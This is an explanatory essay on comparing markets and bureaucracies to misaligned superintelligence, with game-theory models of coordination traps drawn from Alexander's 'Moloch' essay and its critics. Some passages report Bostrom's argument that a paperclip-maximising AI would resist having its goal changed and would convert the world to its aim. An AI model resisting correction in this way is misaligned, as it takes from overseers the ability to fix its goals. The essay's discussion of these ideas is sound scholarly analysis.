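# Moloch: markets and bureaucracies as an analogy for misaligned superintelligence

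## What the analogy claims

Scientists who compete for a fixed pool of grant money must each decide how long to spend on their applications. A more polished application draws money away from rivals, so each scientist has a reason to spend a little more time than the others. When all of them do this, they end up with roughly the same shares as before, but have lost hours they would rather have spent on research. A scientist who doesn't put in the extra time loses funding to those who do.

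Many writers compare markets, states and large organisations to a misaligned superintelligence, an artificial mind that is far more capable than any person and works toward something people do not want. They argue that markets and bureaucracies already push hard toward outcomes that nobody inside them chose. The best-known version of the argument is a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who called the forces behind these outcomes Moloch. In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god whose worshippers sacrifice children. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl".

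### Why the scientists cannot simply stop

A small model makes the grant case exact. Suppose ten scientists compete for a pool that is worth 1,000 hours of work to them, and each receives a share in proportion to the hours they spend on applications. If one scientist spends x hours and the other nine spend S hours between them, that scientist's net gain is

1,000 × x / (x + S) − x.

The gain is greatest when 1,000 × S / (x + S)² = 1. If all ten scientists make the same choice, S = 9x, so x = 90. Each spends 90 hours to win money worth 100 hours, a net gain of 10 hours.

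This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A scientist who cuts back alone to 45 hours comes out about 8 hours ahead instead of 10. But if all ten cut back to 9 hours, each would still win 100 and come out 91 ahead. For the scientists, that would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. However, if they all promised to stick to 9 hours, each would have a large reason to break the promise. With the other nine at 9 hours, a scientist who puts in about 204 comes out roughly 512 ahead, and each of the others drops to about 23.

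A coordination failure is an outcome, like the one at 90 hours, that everyone would trade for another available outcome but no one can escape by acting alone. Not all Nash equilibria are coordination failures; many are harmless, such as the one in which all drivers keep to the same side of the road. The model also assumes that long applications do nothing for science. If they help the funder pick better projects, some of the 900 hours are well spent, and we would need evidence to tell whether the cut benefits everyone, including the funder and the public.

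### Slightly wrong objectives and capable machines

The other half of the analogy comes from artificial intelligence research. An optimiser is a system that reliably moves the world toward a narrow set of states, and returns to that course when something disturbs it. A thermostat is a weak optimiser, and a good chess program is a strong one, but only at chess. An optimiser is misaligned when it pursues or produces something other than what the people concerned want.

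Misalignment can arise without malice or even a large mistake. Designers who cannot specify what they want in a form that a machine can score will use a measurable proxy instead. Suppose a newspaper sets a program to raise its readership figures. A weak program might repair slow-loading pages, which also helps readers. A stronger one would soon use up such improvements, and might then discover that inventing scandals raises the figures further. Both programs have the same objective, but the stronger one does more harm because it can find ways to raise the figures that don't serve the designers' purpose. It will also sacrifice any amount of whatever the objective leaves out, such as accuracy, for a small gain in what the objective counts.

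The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest humans at almost everything, including scientific discovery, judgement and social skills. He then imagined one whose top goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. A factory manager with the same goal does little harm, because the manager controls one factory and answers to other people.

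Bostrom also argued that a paperclip maximiser could not be persuaded to change its goal, because an agent judges each option by the goals it holds at the time. The machine would foresee that adopting a kinder goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would reject the change and resist anyone who tried to impose it. He limited this argument to systems with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and remarked that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may not have one. That restriction matters for the analogy because it is far from obvious that a market or a ministry has a top goal either.

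Paperclips are a deliberately arbitrary goal, so the example shows what a capable system could do with a bad objective but gives little evidence of how likely designers are to give it one. Bostrom did suggest two ways it could happen. A well-meaning team might make a serious error in the goal system, or the machine might create a future that people now think desirable but that turns out to lack things essential to human flourishing. The second is closer to the worry about proxies.

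### Four claims that travel together

Writers who compare markets or bureaucracies to a misaligned superintelligence usually assert several things at once. Four of them need separate names:

- The selection claim: competition removes any value that costs its holder something.
- The target claim: organisations come to serve their measured targets at the expense of their purpose.
- The agency claim: a market, state or corporation is itself an optimiser, perhaps a superintelligent one.
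- The inference claim: what people know of such systems tells them what superintelligent AI would do.

None of these entails any of the others, as a few invented cases show.

In a hypothetical town with many bakers and thin profits, bakers who close on Sundays lose customers to those who open, and after some years only seven-day bakers are left. The selection claim is true of this town, but the target claim is false because every bakery still does what its owner set it up to do, which is to sell bread and make a living. The town's bread trade is also not an optimiser. If the council banned Sunday opening, the bakers might well be relieved, and nothing would steer the town back to seven-day baking. The example is also no guide to a single AI system without rivals, because no competitor could drive it out.

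A public hospital with no competitors can fit only the target claim. Suppose a ministry judges it by its average waiting time, and staff respond by treating quick cases first while difficult ones wait. The hospital doesn't have to be an agent for this to happen, because it is enough that several employees each want a good report. An AI system that had learned to pursue its intended purpose, rather than a measure of it, would not have this fault.

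The agency claim applies to a well-run lifeboat service, which is an optimiser by the definition above. It keeps the number of drownings low, recruits when crew members leave, and raises money when funds run short. It has no rivals to erode its values, and it does what its founders hoped. An observer can also learn very little from it about a machine that has no volunteers inside it.

The example of the lifeboat service supports only the weaker form of the agency claim. Calling an organisation superintelligent is a much stronger claim, and Bostrom rejected it outright in the paper that introduced the paperclip example. He wrote that corporations and the scientific community can perform intellectual feats beyond any individual, but that they are not integrated enough to count as intellects and do worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with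 the scientific community. Alexander is more guarded on this point than his image of a demon suggests. In a passage that Liberman quotes, he wrote that thinking of the system as an agent shows how far it is from being one.

The inference claim concerns the link between two subjects, so it could be true or false regardless of the other three claims. Suppose competition generally doesn't eliminate values that put competitors at a disadvantage, organisations keep to their purposes, and no market is an optimiser. If AI systems resembled markets and organisations in the ways that matter, we could still draw conclusions about AI from them, and those conclusions would be reassuring. Conversely, corporations might be ruthless optimisers and still be poor evidence about AI, because they depend on human employees who get tired, disagree and sometimes refuse. Bostrom warned against assuming that artificial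 minds would behave like human or animal ones. He did not extend the warning to institutions, but if artificial minds need not resemble people, it is hard to see why they should resemble groups of people.

It matters to separate the four claims because they depend on very different kinds of evidence. Records of which firms survive are relevant to the selection claim but barely relevant to the agency claim. A scandal over falsified hospital figures is relevant to the target claim, but by itself it is no reason to think that the health service has a will of its own.

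### Forerunners

The comparison is much older than Alexander's essay, though earlier writers each had only parts of it. In 1863 the *Press*, a New Zealand newspaper, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to people as plants and animals are shaped by natural selection. People improve machines out of self-interest, and in doing so become, day by day, "more subservient to them". He recommended destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. The letter is playful, and its machines are kind masters who would look after people much as people look after horses and dogs. Its serious point is that a species could lose control of its future through a long series of useful steps, without any hostile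 act.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought Butler's remarks were more figures of speech than science. His own version is closer to the modern analogy. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954 edition), he recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at a factory. Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn would take requests just as literally, and that one that can learn would not be obliged to decide as its owners would have. He then applied the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", meaning bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations that use people as cogs and levers. He warned that people who put the wrong question to either kind of machine will get the wrong answer. This is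 an early form of the inference claim, and it runs in both directions. Wiener stopped short of the agency claim. He called the genie that stands for a whole corporation a "unifying figure of speech", though he thought it no less fearsome for that.

The British philosopher Nick Land wrote in *Machinic Desire* (1993) that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space" that has to assemble itself from its enemy's resources. He thought "greed" was the wrong word for the pursuit of profit, because the process does not depend on anyone's character. Matthew d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* condenses the position to "capitalism is AI". Other writers only compare the two, but Land treats them as identical, which makes the inference claim redundant. He also wanted the process to go faster and called for ever less restrained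 markets. His essay is closer to prophecy than to argument, and it contains no test that could show the identity to be false.

Bostrom made the selection claim in nearly its later form in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He considered a world in which people could copy and edit minds, and those minds competed without restraint. Such a world might grow rich and technologically advanced while losing the activities that make life worth living, and perhaps consciousness itself, because they gave no competitive advantage. As a remedy, he considered a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order that could prevent any rival from arising.

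## Alexander's essay and the traps it describes

Bostrom's worry about unrestrained competition reached a far wider audience ten years later, when Alexander (2014) connected it to Ginsberg's poem "Howl" in *Meditations on Moloch*. He published the essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014. That month he had been reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a piece by Nick Land and the second part of "Howl", and he came to think that all three writers were describing different parts of the same thing.

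Ginsberg asks in his poem what monster of cement and aluminium ate people's brains and imagination, and he answers that it was Moloch. *Moloch's bargain* counts 39 uses of the name in that part of the poem. Many commentators take Moloch to mean capitalism, which Alexander thought was a large part of the meaning but not all of it. He posed the puzzle with a dialogue from the *Principia Discordia*, a joke scripture of the 1960s, in which a man complains to a goddess that people everywhere hurt one another. She asks what is wrong with that if it is what they want. He says that nobody wants it and everybody hates it, and she replies that they should stop, then.

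The essay is about why they don't. Alexander used the image of a demon to show how unlike an agent the system is, so his answer involves no actual demon or hidden will.

### From an absurd country to a general rule

Bostrom had mentioned in passing the possibility of a dystopia that has no dictator and that every citizen hates, including the leaders. To illustrate it, Alexander imagined a country with two rules. Every person must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks. If anyone breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, all the other citizens must unite to kill that person. This includes anyone who refuses to join in a killing. As long as people expect one another to obey, each person is safest obeying, so the shocks continue.

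He admitted that the country was contrived, and followed it with ten cases that he took to be closer to life:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- an auction in which someone ends up paying $10 for a one-dollar bill
- fish farms that foul a shared lake
- rats that breed until their island can barely feed them
- sweatshop owners who cannot pay more than their rivals do
- parents who take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools
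- the spread of farming, which may have made life worse than hunting and gathering did
- arms races
- cancer
- governments that cut taxes and regulation to attract business.

In these cases, the better outcome is easy to see from what Alexander called a god's-eye view, but no participant within the system can bring it about.

Alexander then describes milder traps in education, science, government corruption and the US Congress. In these, something such as social stigma stops the race to the bottom partway, but the competition still causes steady waste. Students collect credentials mainly to impress employers, journals fail to switch to more reliable methods, and legislators keep subsidies that hardly anyone defends on principle.

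Alexander thought one principle united the traps. In a competition for some X, somebody finds a way to get more X by giving up something else of value. Those who make the trade prosper, and those who refuse die out. Once all the survivors have made it, their relative positions are the same as before, but they are all worse off in absolute terms. This repeats until there is nothing left to trade away. This is a strong form of the selection claim, and we would need evidence about survival to know whether competition works this way over time.

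Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, a blogger's digest of the essay, gives a small example. The public schools in the blogger's area moved the start of the year from late August to early August to give pupils more teaching before the year-end tests. If all schools do the same, no school will have an advantage, and families will have lost their August holidays.

However, the principle does not fit all ten cases, as José Luis Ricón pointed out around the end of 2015 in *slaying alexanders moloch*, an almost case-by-case reply to the essay on his blog, Nintil. He asked which other value the players sacrifice in the prisoner's dilemma or the dollar auction. There is none, because the prisoners care about years in jail and end up with too many, and the bidders care about money and lose it. Both games are coordination failures or something close to it, but neither is a multipolar trap, in which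 many competitors gain by giving up something they all value.

Alexander also compared institutions to rivers. He thought one can predict the shape of institutions by assuming that people obey incentives, just as one can predict a river's course from the terrain by assuming that water obeys gravity. Ricón replied on Nintil that the strongest version of this claim implies that people would behave identically wherever the incentives were identical. He doubted that giving Liberia Finland's incentives would turn it into a Nordic country. If he is right, beliefs about fairness also shape what institutions do, and one cannot predict a bad outcome from bad incentives alone.

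### The lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander gave figures for the fish farm example, which he called the core of his objection to libertarianism. A thousand companies each own one farm on the same lake. In clean water, a farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run.

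If k farms run without a filter, then

a farm with a filter earns 700 − k,

a farm without one earns 1,000 − k.

An owner who switches off a filter raises k by one, so their earnings rise from 700 − k dollars to 999 − k. They gain $299 however many other owners filter. But if everyone switches off, k is 1,000 and every farm earns nothing, when each could have earned $700 if all of them had filtered.

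In the story, an owner called Steve is the first to switch off his filter, and he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Others copy him. By the time 400 farms have switched off their filters, Steve earns $600, less than he did at the start, and the owners who still filter earn $300. Steve then organises a pact to filter. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999, and the decline begins again.

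With k filters off, the farms together earn $700 × (1,000 − k), so each filter switched off lowers their combined earnings by $700. The owner who switches it off gains $299, and each of the other 999 loses $1. None of them loses enough from Mike's waste to spend much time stopping him.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let c be the cost of a filter, d the damage that one unfiltered farm does to each farm, and n the number of farms, each with a separate owner. Filtering is worthwhile for the group but not for the individual when

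d < c < n × d.

In words, the filter costs more than the damage its owner would suffer without it, but less than the damage to all the farms combined. On this lake, 1 < 300 < 1,000. If a filter cost 50 cents, every owner would run one without being asked. If it cost $1,200, the farms would be better off with dirty water. On a lake with only 200 farms, one farm's waste would do $200 of damage, so a $300 filter would waste money, and it would be wrong to blame Moloch for the murky water, at least as far as the farms' own profits go.

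The outcome also depends on how many companies own the farms. A company that owns m farms loses m dollars a month for each filter it switches off, so it will keep its filters running if m is above 300. Among equally selfish companies, three that each own a third of the farms would keep the water clean without any pact, but four that each own 250 farms would not.

### Different games under one name

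The lake and the country of electric shocks differ in what one participant would do if sure that everybody else was about to cooperate. A farm owner would still switch off the filter, but a citizen who was certain that nobody would enforce the rules would stop the shocks.

The lake is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. In the original version, the police question two suspects separately. Whatever one suspect does, the other gets a shorter sentence by informing. But if both inform, both serve longer than if both had kept silent. Better information would not help, because each player already knows everything relevant and still does better by defecting.

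The shock country is an assurance game, in which cooperating is the best choice for anyone who expects the rest to cooperate. It has two equilibria, one in which everybody obeys the rules and one in which nobody does, and only expectations keep people in the first. Suppose that freedom from the shocks is worth 1 to a citizen and being killed is worth −100. If there is a probability q that the others will enforce the rules, the expected value of stopping is (1 − q) − 100q, which is positive only when q is below 1/101, or about 1%. So even if everyone privately hates the system, a citizen has to be almost certain that the others will hold back, and they have to be almost certain of each other. Game theorists call the required state common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. The ban on speaking against the rules matters so much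 in Alexander's example because it keeps citizens from reaching that state.

On Nintil, Ricón described how the ban might fail. Somebody tells their relatives over dinner that the system is nonsense. The relatives agree, and since they don't expect their own family to kill them, the rules no longer bind that household. Friends then tell friends, one at a time, until the rules collapse. Ricón conceded that he had added family loyalty to an example that didn't mention it, which seems fair, since every real country has families. The risk to each dissident depends on how many people they tell. If each conversation carries a 1% chance of betrayal, a dissident who has 100 of them has a 37% chance of surviving, while one who tells three people and lets them spread the word has a 97% chance.

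He also thought that the closest real cases, such as religious sects or North Korea, last because their members have only the information the system gives them and so see nothing wrong with it. If so, these cases are not coordination failures, since the members would not trade the system for another.

In the dollar auction, the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest wins the dollar. Suppose the bids stand at $5.00 and $4.95. The lower bidder loses $4.95 by stopping, but only $4.05 by bidding $5.05 and winning, so another bid looks sensible. The other bidder can then reason in the same way. Unlike the farm owners, these players can avoid all harm by never bidding. Ricón suggested that a player could instead open at one cent and sign an enforceable contract to outbid anyone who joins in.

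Second jobs and early school terms are positional arms races, in which people compete for rank or for a fixed stock of something, such as houses near good schools. Scientists who polish their grant applications are in a similar race. The individual payoffs resemble those in the lake example, where filters produce clean water, but the extra effort in a positional race may produce nothing. If every family worked fewer hours, each could still live in the same house.

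Several other cases may not involve a game at all. Ricón objected that cells do not respond to incentives, and that a cell that could weigh its prospects would not turn cancerous, because it would die with the body. The rats and the early farmers do make choices, but the argument about them requires only that groups that breed or fight more effectively replace the others.

Corporate subsidies fail as an example in another way. The companies that receive them want them to continue, so not everybody would trade this outcome for another. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the sweatshops, whose customers benefit from cheap clothes.

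| Structure | Cases from Alexander | What one participant does if all the others cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | The two prisoners, fish farms, sweatshop owners, tax-cutting governments | Defects anyway |
| Assurance game | The shock country, perhaps scientific journals | Cooperates |
| Positional arms race | Second jobs, education, armies | Tries to get ahead |
| Escalation | The dollar auction | Bids a few cents and wins |
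| Selection, with or without choice | Rats, the spread of farming, cancer | The question hardly applies |
| Conflict of interest | Subsidies, favours in Congress | Keeps the benefit |

Some of these placements are debatable. Ricón described arms races as having two equilibria, one in which no country spends on weapons and one in which all spend everything they can. That makes them assurance games, which is correct if each government would be content to disarm once its rivals had. If each would rather be the only one with weapons, an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma and reassurance will not end it. Outsiders find it hard to observe which outcome a government prefers. Moontower Meta sorts the traps much more coarsely, putting the auction and the overused commons under the prisoner's dilemma and nearly everything else under races to the bottom. This sorting doesn't separate the traps that trust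 could end from the rest.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted such failures by their causes in "Moloch's Toolbox", a chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In the first group, the people who make a decision would not themselves benefit from a better one. In the second, the decision-makers lack information that somebody else has but cannot credibly pass on. In the third, a system is broken in several places at once, so no one person can improve it, even though a coordinated move to a better arrangement would last.

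This scheme groups the traps differently from the sorting by games. The fish farms belong in the first group, since an owner who pays for a filter receives only $1 of the $1,000 of benefit. The subsidies belong there too, although game theory puts them in a different category. The shock country belongs in the third group. The second group has no counterpart in the table, but it covers common problems, such as a factory whose workers cannot tell how dangerous the building is. Talking can resolve a trap of the third kind, and reliable inspections can resolve one of the second, but the first kind requires somebody to change the payoffs.

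### Four brakes, and what technology does to them

If nothing limited the general principle, everyone would already be living at subsistence level. Alexander gives four reasons why they are not. In the passage Moontower Meta quotes, he calls three of them bad and the fourth good.

Excess resources, or slack, are the first brake on these traps. People who have more than they need to survive can pursue art, philosophy and love, even if these don't help them compete. Following the economist Robin Hanson, Alexander called the present a "dream time", an unusual period of plenty that will end when population growth or competition uses up the surplus.

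The second protection is physical limits. A slave-owner who works people to death loses their labour, so even a purely selfish owner has some reason to feed them and let them rest, but this protection is very weak. Alexander took slavery in the American South to have been economically inefficient. Ricón, writing on Nintil, cited the work of the economic historian Robert Fogel to argue that it was not. If Fogel was right, slave-owners could be very cruel and still make a profit.

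The third brake is that many competitions reward people for serving others. Companies win partly by pleasing customers, and politicians partly by pleasing voters. Alexander's example was coffee grown in Ethiopia for American buyers. A plantation must satisfy its customers and offer conditions that workers will accept. But suppose the growers find a toxic pesticide that customers know nothing about. Sales no longer depend on the customers' health, so competition stops protecting it. If somebody invents a coffee-picking robot, competition stops protecting the pickers too. Competition protected a rare bird on the land only if buyers or workers cared about it.

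Sales are a proxy for what customers want, so the need to sell restrains companies only as far as the proxy is accurate. Alexander thought democracy had the same weakness. He believed shorter prison terms would be good policy, but a politician who supports them risks being blamed for any crime a released prisoner commits. Ricón agreed with him about this case.

The fourth is coordination. Governments can keep people out of traps by changing their incentives, for example by punishing polluters. Alexander wrote that social codes, guilds, friendships, schools and religions do this too. But these institutions consist of people who compete for jobs and status, so they can fall into traps of their own. A ruler with no rivals would escape that problem, but would also be free to behave like Stalin. Alexander called the choice between poor coordination and tyranny a really hard problem and left it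 unresolved.

He then argued that technology weakens all four. A slave-owner with nutrient drinks, stimulants and GPS trackers could get more work out of people than was once physically possible. If computers could run copies of human minds, the population could grow as fast as anyone could build hardware, and the surplus would vanish. Robots would let companies do without workers, and better propaganda would help politicians win votes without serving voters. He acknowledged that technology might improve coordination, but feared markets that no majority could trace or stop, and a superintelligence that held most of the power by itself.

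These possibilities all involve technology weakening the brakes, but technology has also strengthened them. Industrial invention created much of the surplus that the first brake depends on. On the lake, if inspectors catch one cheat in ten each month, a fine has to exceed $2,990 to make cheating unprofitable. A cheap sensor that detects every unfiltered farm lowers that threshold to $299. Alexander gave no way to estimate which effect is larger, so his conclusion that the limit of technological progress is "very bad" is a forecast that his examples don't establish.

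Alexander saw two likely endings. The first is a superintelligence like the paperclip maximiser. The second, which he took from Hanson, is an unrestrained competition between copied and edited minds, like the one Bostrom had described in 2004. A well-run community that walled itself off would still fall to foreign armies, diseases or economic competition. He therefore hoped for a "Gardener", a superintelligence with human values that would rule the whole universe and end such competition, much as Bostrom's singleton would.

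Only the second ending follows from the traps. Ricón complained on Nintil that the argument had moved from polluting fishermen to paperclip maximisers, which are a different kind of problem. Alexander called the paperclip machine the ultimate trap, but a machine that has defeated everyone has no competitors to force it to give up its values. It destroys human values because it never held them. The fish farm example may help explain why people would rush to build such a machine, but it explains very little about what the machine would do afterwards.

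### How many of the traps cooperation can open

Ricón's general reply was that Alexander's traps hold people who are completely selfish and act alone, and that few people are like that. He thought it would be enough to assume that people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. In real life, people also meet repeatedly, talk to each other and sign contracts. The lake example includes figures, so we can use it to work out how much each of these remedies can do.

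Repeated play sustains cooperation better than one might expect. Suppose every owner filters as long as all the others do, and that after a single lapse everyone switches off their filters for good. An owner who cheats earns $999 this month and nothing afterwards, instead of $700 every month. Cheating then pays only for an owner who values next month's money at less than about 30% of this month's. But filters can also fail by accident. If each has a 0.1% chance of breaking down in a given month, at least one will break in 63% of months, and the arrangement would soon collapse. Owners could respond more gently to a lapse, but unlike two people who deal with each other every week, they would have to find out who caused it and agree on what to do.

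A little altruism isn't enough to keep the lake clean. If being 95% selfish means valuing a dollar of someone else's loss at five cents, an owner who switches off a filter counts the $999 of harm to others as about $50, well short of the $299 gain. The owner would have to value other people's dollars at about 30 cents to keep the filter on. A small amount of concern is enough when the harm is very large compared with the cost of preventing it. If the filter cost $40, the same 5% would be enough.

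Ricón's main answer is contracts. On Nintil, he proposed that the farmers sign an agreement that binds them only if they all sign, like a crowdfunding pledge. Each farmer would then be choosing between earning $700 and earning nothing, so each would sign. After that, a court would fine anyone who switched off a filter.

This would work if every farmer believed that a single refusal would kill the agreement. But if Mike refused, the other 999 would still do better with a contract among themselves, which would give them $699 each instead of nothing, and Mike would get $999. If he can foresee this, he has a good reason not to sign, and so does everyone else. Alexander had made the same point about his own pact.

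The farmers could insist that they will never sign without Mike, but he could then demand money for his signature. Ricón calculated that if the holdout receives a payment P from each of the others, he earns 700 + 999P, each of them earns 700 − P, and the total is still $700,000. Ricón therefore treated the problem as one of distribution, which courts could settle by deciding whether anyone had a right to pollute. But the total stays the same only if the farmers reach an agreement. If two holdouts each demand $400 from everyone else, the others would have to pay $800 each to gain $700, so there would be no deal.

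A court that can forbid pollution keeps the lake safe. Alexander would not have disagreed, because he had already listed coordination as one of his brakes. He counted such arrangements as a kind of government, while Ricón, who was defending libertarianism, preferred to call them governance and thought people could often supply them without a state. The choice of word matters for politics, but either way somebody has to make the farmers comply. A reader named Chris Waterguy made a similar point about a fishery at Port Lameron Harbour in the comments on Nintil. The local fishers treat eleven miles of coast as exclusively theirs and defend it against outsiders, which Waterguy considered coercion.

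Ricón's reply is strongest on the shock country and the dollar auction. To escape the shock country, people need to learn what others are willing to do. In the dollar auction, it may be enough for one person to explain the rules before the bidding starts. His case is also strong on the two-person prisoner's dilemma, because most real dilemmas of this kind recur. He cited a 2013 experiment by Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange as evidence that even actual prisoners often cooperate.

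Governments do not seem to race to the bottom as a general rule. According to the research Ricón cites, countries have not competed to weaken their pollution controls or environmental certification, although they show some signs of competing to weaken employment protection. Ricón called the matter an empirical question and granted that the simple model may hold in some cases.

His treatment of business is more mixed. He pointed out that perfect competition, in which companies can pursue only profit, does not exist. Real companies have some choice, and competitors sometimes escape the trap by agreeing to stop fighting. PayPal and X.com merged in 2000 rather than exhaust each other, and manufacturers of cathode-ray tubes formed a cartel to shrink their dying industry in an orderly way. However, a cartel's escape can harm its customers, just as two guilty suspects who both keep silent harm the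 public. Some traps are therefore worth keeping, and competition law exists partly to stop sellers from escaping them.

Ricón's case is weaker on the Malthusian trap. Advanced economies escaped it after the Industrial Revolution, and many now have fertility rates below two children per woman. But Ricón acknowledged that the escape was an unplanned side effect of innovation. It is an example of Alexander's first brake, surplus resources, and doesn't show that people could restrain themselves if the surplus ran out.

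The arms race example also partly survives Ricón's objections. He pointed to shrinking nuclear stockpiles, lower American military spending as a share of the economy, and countries that live happily without armies. These are real achievements, though such trends can reverse. He added that the Cold War was a massive arms race and "we're still around". This is poor evidence, because if humanity had not survived, nobody would be left to report it.

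He conceded education almost entirely and called it one of the most Molochian examples, though he hoped online learning would help. He also agreed in part about science and Congress. In education, a student who gives up the credential still loses to those who keep it, and there are far too many students and employers to agree on a pact. No authority can bind rival states the way a court can bind the polluters of a single lake.

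At the end of his reply on Nintil, Ricón divided the problems in Alexander's essay into those that somebody knows how to solve and those that nobody does. He put nearly all of the present-day traps in the first group. The second group contained two problems, the badly designed superintelligence and the competition between copied minds.

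## How competition removes what does not pay

Alexander's general principle implies that competition will eventually remove any value that puts its holder at a disadvantage. Even where people can't agree to stop this, a value that would take five centuries to vanish is much less worrying than one that would vanish in thirty years.

### The speed of selection

Suppose that some furniture makers pay for fans that keep wood dust out of their workers' lungs, and others don't. Customers cannot tell the difference, and no law requires the fans. The careful firms have higher costs, so they grow more slowly. If s is the gap between the two growth rates, then after t years

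odds = starting odds × exp(−st),

where the odds are the careful firms' output divided by the careless firms' output. When careful firms make 99% of the furniture, the odds are 99 to 1. When they make 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. To get from one to the other, the odds have to shrink by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801, which takes 9.19/s years.

| Growth disadvantage (s) | Years from 99% to 50% of the market | Years from 99% to 1% |
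|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 919 | 1,838 |
| 2% a year | 230 | 460 |
| 5% a year | 92 | 184 |
| 20% a year | 23 | 46 |

The selection claim is true in every row, but it matters little in practice in the top one. At 2%, a decline that began in the 1560s would be finishing now. It would be hard to notice at first, because the careful firms would still hold 93% of the market after a century. At 20%, the whole decline would fit within one person's working life.

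The growth disadvantage, s, depends on how owners pay for the fans as well as on what the fans cost. If the fans cost 2% of a firm's capital each year and every owner reinvests all profits, s is 2%. But an owner who pays for the fans by taking a smaller income can reinvest as much as a careless rival does, and will grow just as fast. Selection of this kind acts only on growth, so people can keep a value for as long as they are able and willing to pay for it out of their own income.

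The formula also assumes that the value has a net cost. If the fans reduce sick leave enough to pay for themselves, s is zero or negative, and careful firms keep or increase their share.

Conditions must also stay the same long enough for competition to remove the careful firms. Suppose that after 20 years a new law requires fans, or a new glue makes sawing unnecessary. With a disadvantage of 2%, the careful firms would have slipped only from 99% to 98.5% by then. With a disadvantage of 20%, they would be down to 64%. If the law, technology or taste changes faster than selection works, selection will keep starting again in a new direction.

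Finally, new firms must resemble the successful old ones. Let p be the careful firms' share of the market. Each year, new firms take over a fraction m of the market, and a fraction q of the new firms are careful. Then p changes each year by

−s × p × (1 − p) + m × (q − p).

If founders copy existing firms in proportion to their output, q equals p, the second term vanishes, and the careful firms die out as fast as the table shows. But if new firms take over 6% of the market each year, and half of all founders buy fans whatever the older firms do, the careful share settles at about 42% with a disadvantage of 2%, and at about 13% with a disadvantage of 20%. Careful firms survive in this market because founders with a conscience keep replacing the ones that competition removes.

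### Whether firms inherit anything

Yudkowsky doubted that firms meet the inheritance condition. His essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) was a response to Perry Metzger, who had written that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much pressure. He used an equation named after the geneticist George Price:

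change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic).

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and fitness here means success in reproducing. If we score careful furniture makers as 1 and careless ones as 0, the equation gives the same result as the model above: the careful share falls by s × p × (1 − p) a year. When the market is evenly split and s is 2%, the careful share falls by half a percentage point a year. When the careful share is 99%, it falls by only 0.02 points, because selection depends on variation and there is hardly any.

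The equation contains relative fitness, so a trait does not spread by helping everyone equally. Yudkowsky gave the example of a gene that saves its whole species from extinction. It does not become more common, because those without it are saved too. A filter on the shared lake has almost the same problem, because it also helps the fish farms that did not install one.

This simple form of the equation holds only when offspring have the same characteristics as their parents. Yudkowsky pointed out that much of a corporation's personality comes from its senior people, and that chief executives can't divide like cells. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can build up over no more than about four generations. DNA, by contrast, is copied with roughly one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a gene with a small advantage has time to spread. By the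 exponential formula, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to go from one in 100,000 to all but one in 100,000, and a second gene that depends on it can then arise. Yudkowsky thought that corporations would be at most ten generations into their evolution even if they copied themselves perfectly.

He accepted that incompetent firms go bankrupt, but compared this to what happens with stars. We are less likely to see stars that exploded soon after forming, but that doesn't make future stars last longer. In his view, the complicated features of firms come from the people who design them, and bankruptcy adds only a little further sorting.

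The pseudonymous essayist Gwern reached a similar conclusion in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Corporations vary, and some fail, but they do not replicate. If they did, Gwern argued, the descendants of one very efficient firm from fifty years ago would have taken over every industry by now. He added that bankruptcy is a single bit of feedback on millions or billions of decisions. When a furniture maker goes bankrupt, its rivals can't easily tell whether the cause was its fans, its accountant or its choice of city.

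These are good reasons to doubt that competition builds intricate organisations without human designers, but weaker reasons to doubt that it removes values, because losing a feature is much easier than building one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined tiny self-copying machines that stop multiplying only when a separate circuit switches them off. A single mutation that breaks the circuit could start unlimited growth. Similarly, a furniture maker can unplug its fans without building on changes made by earlier firms, but the loss will last only if new founders leave their fans unplugged too.

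Another commenter observed that firms copy one another's successful ideas without any reproduction, which could be much faster than replacement. If a tenth of the remaining careful owners gave up their fans each year after seeing a careless rival's profits, the careful share would fall from 99% to 1% in about 44 years, slightly faster than with a 20% growth disadvantage, and no firm would have to close. A third commenter replied that firms are slow to copy. From the 1930s to the mid-1980s, W. Edwards Deming and others tried to bring statistical quality control to American manufacturers, and few adopted it. But unplugging a fan is simpler than learning statistics, so this example may be better evidence of how good practices spread than of how bad ones do.

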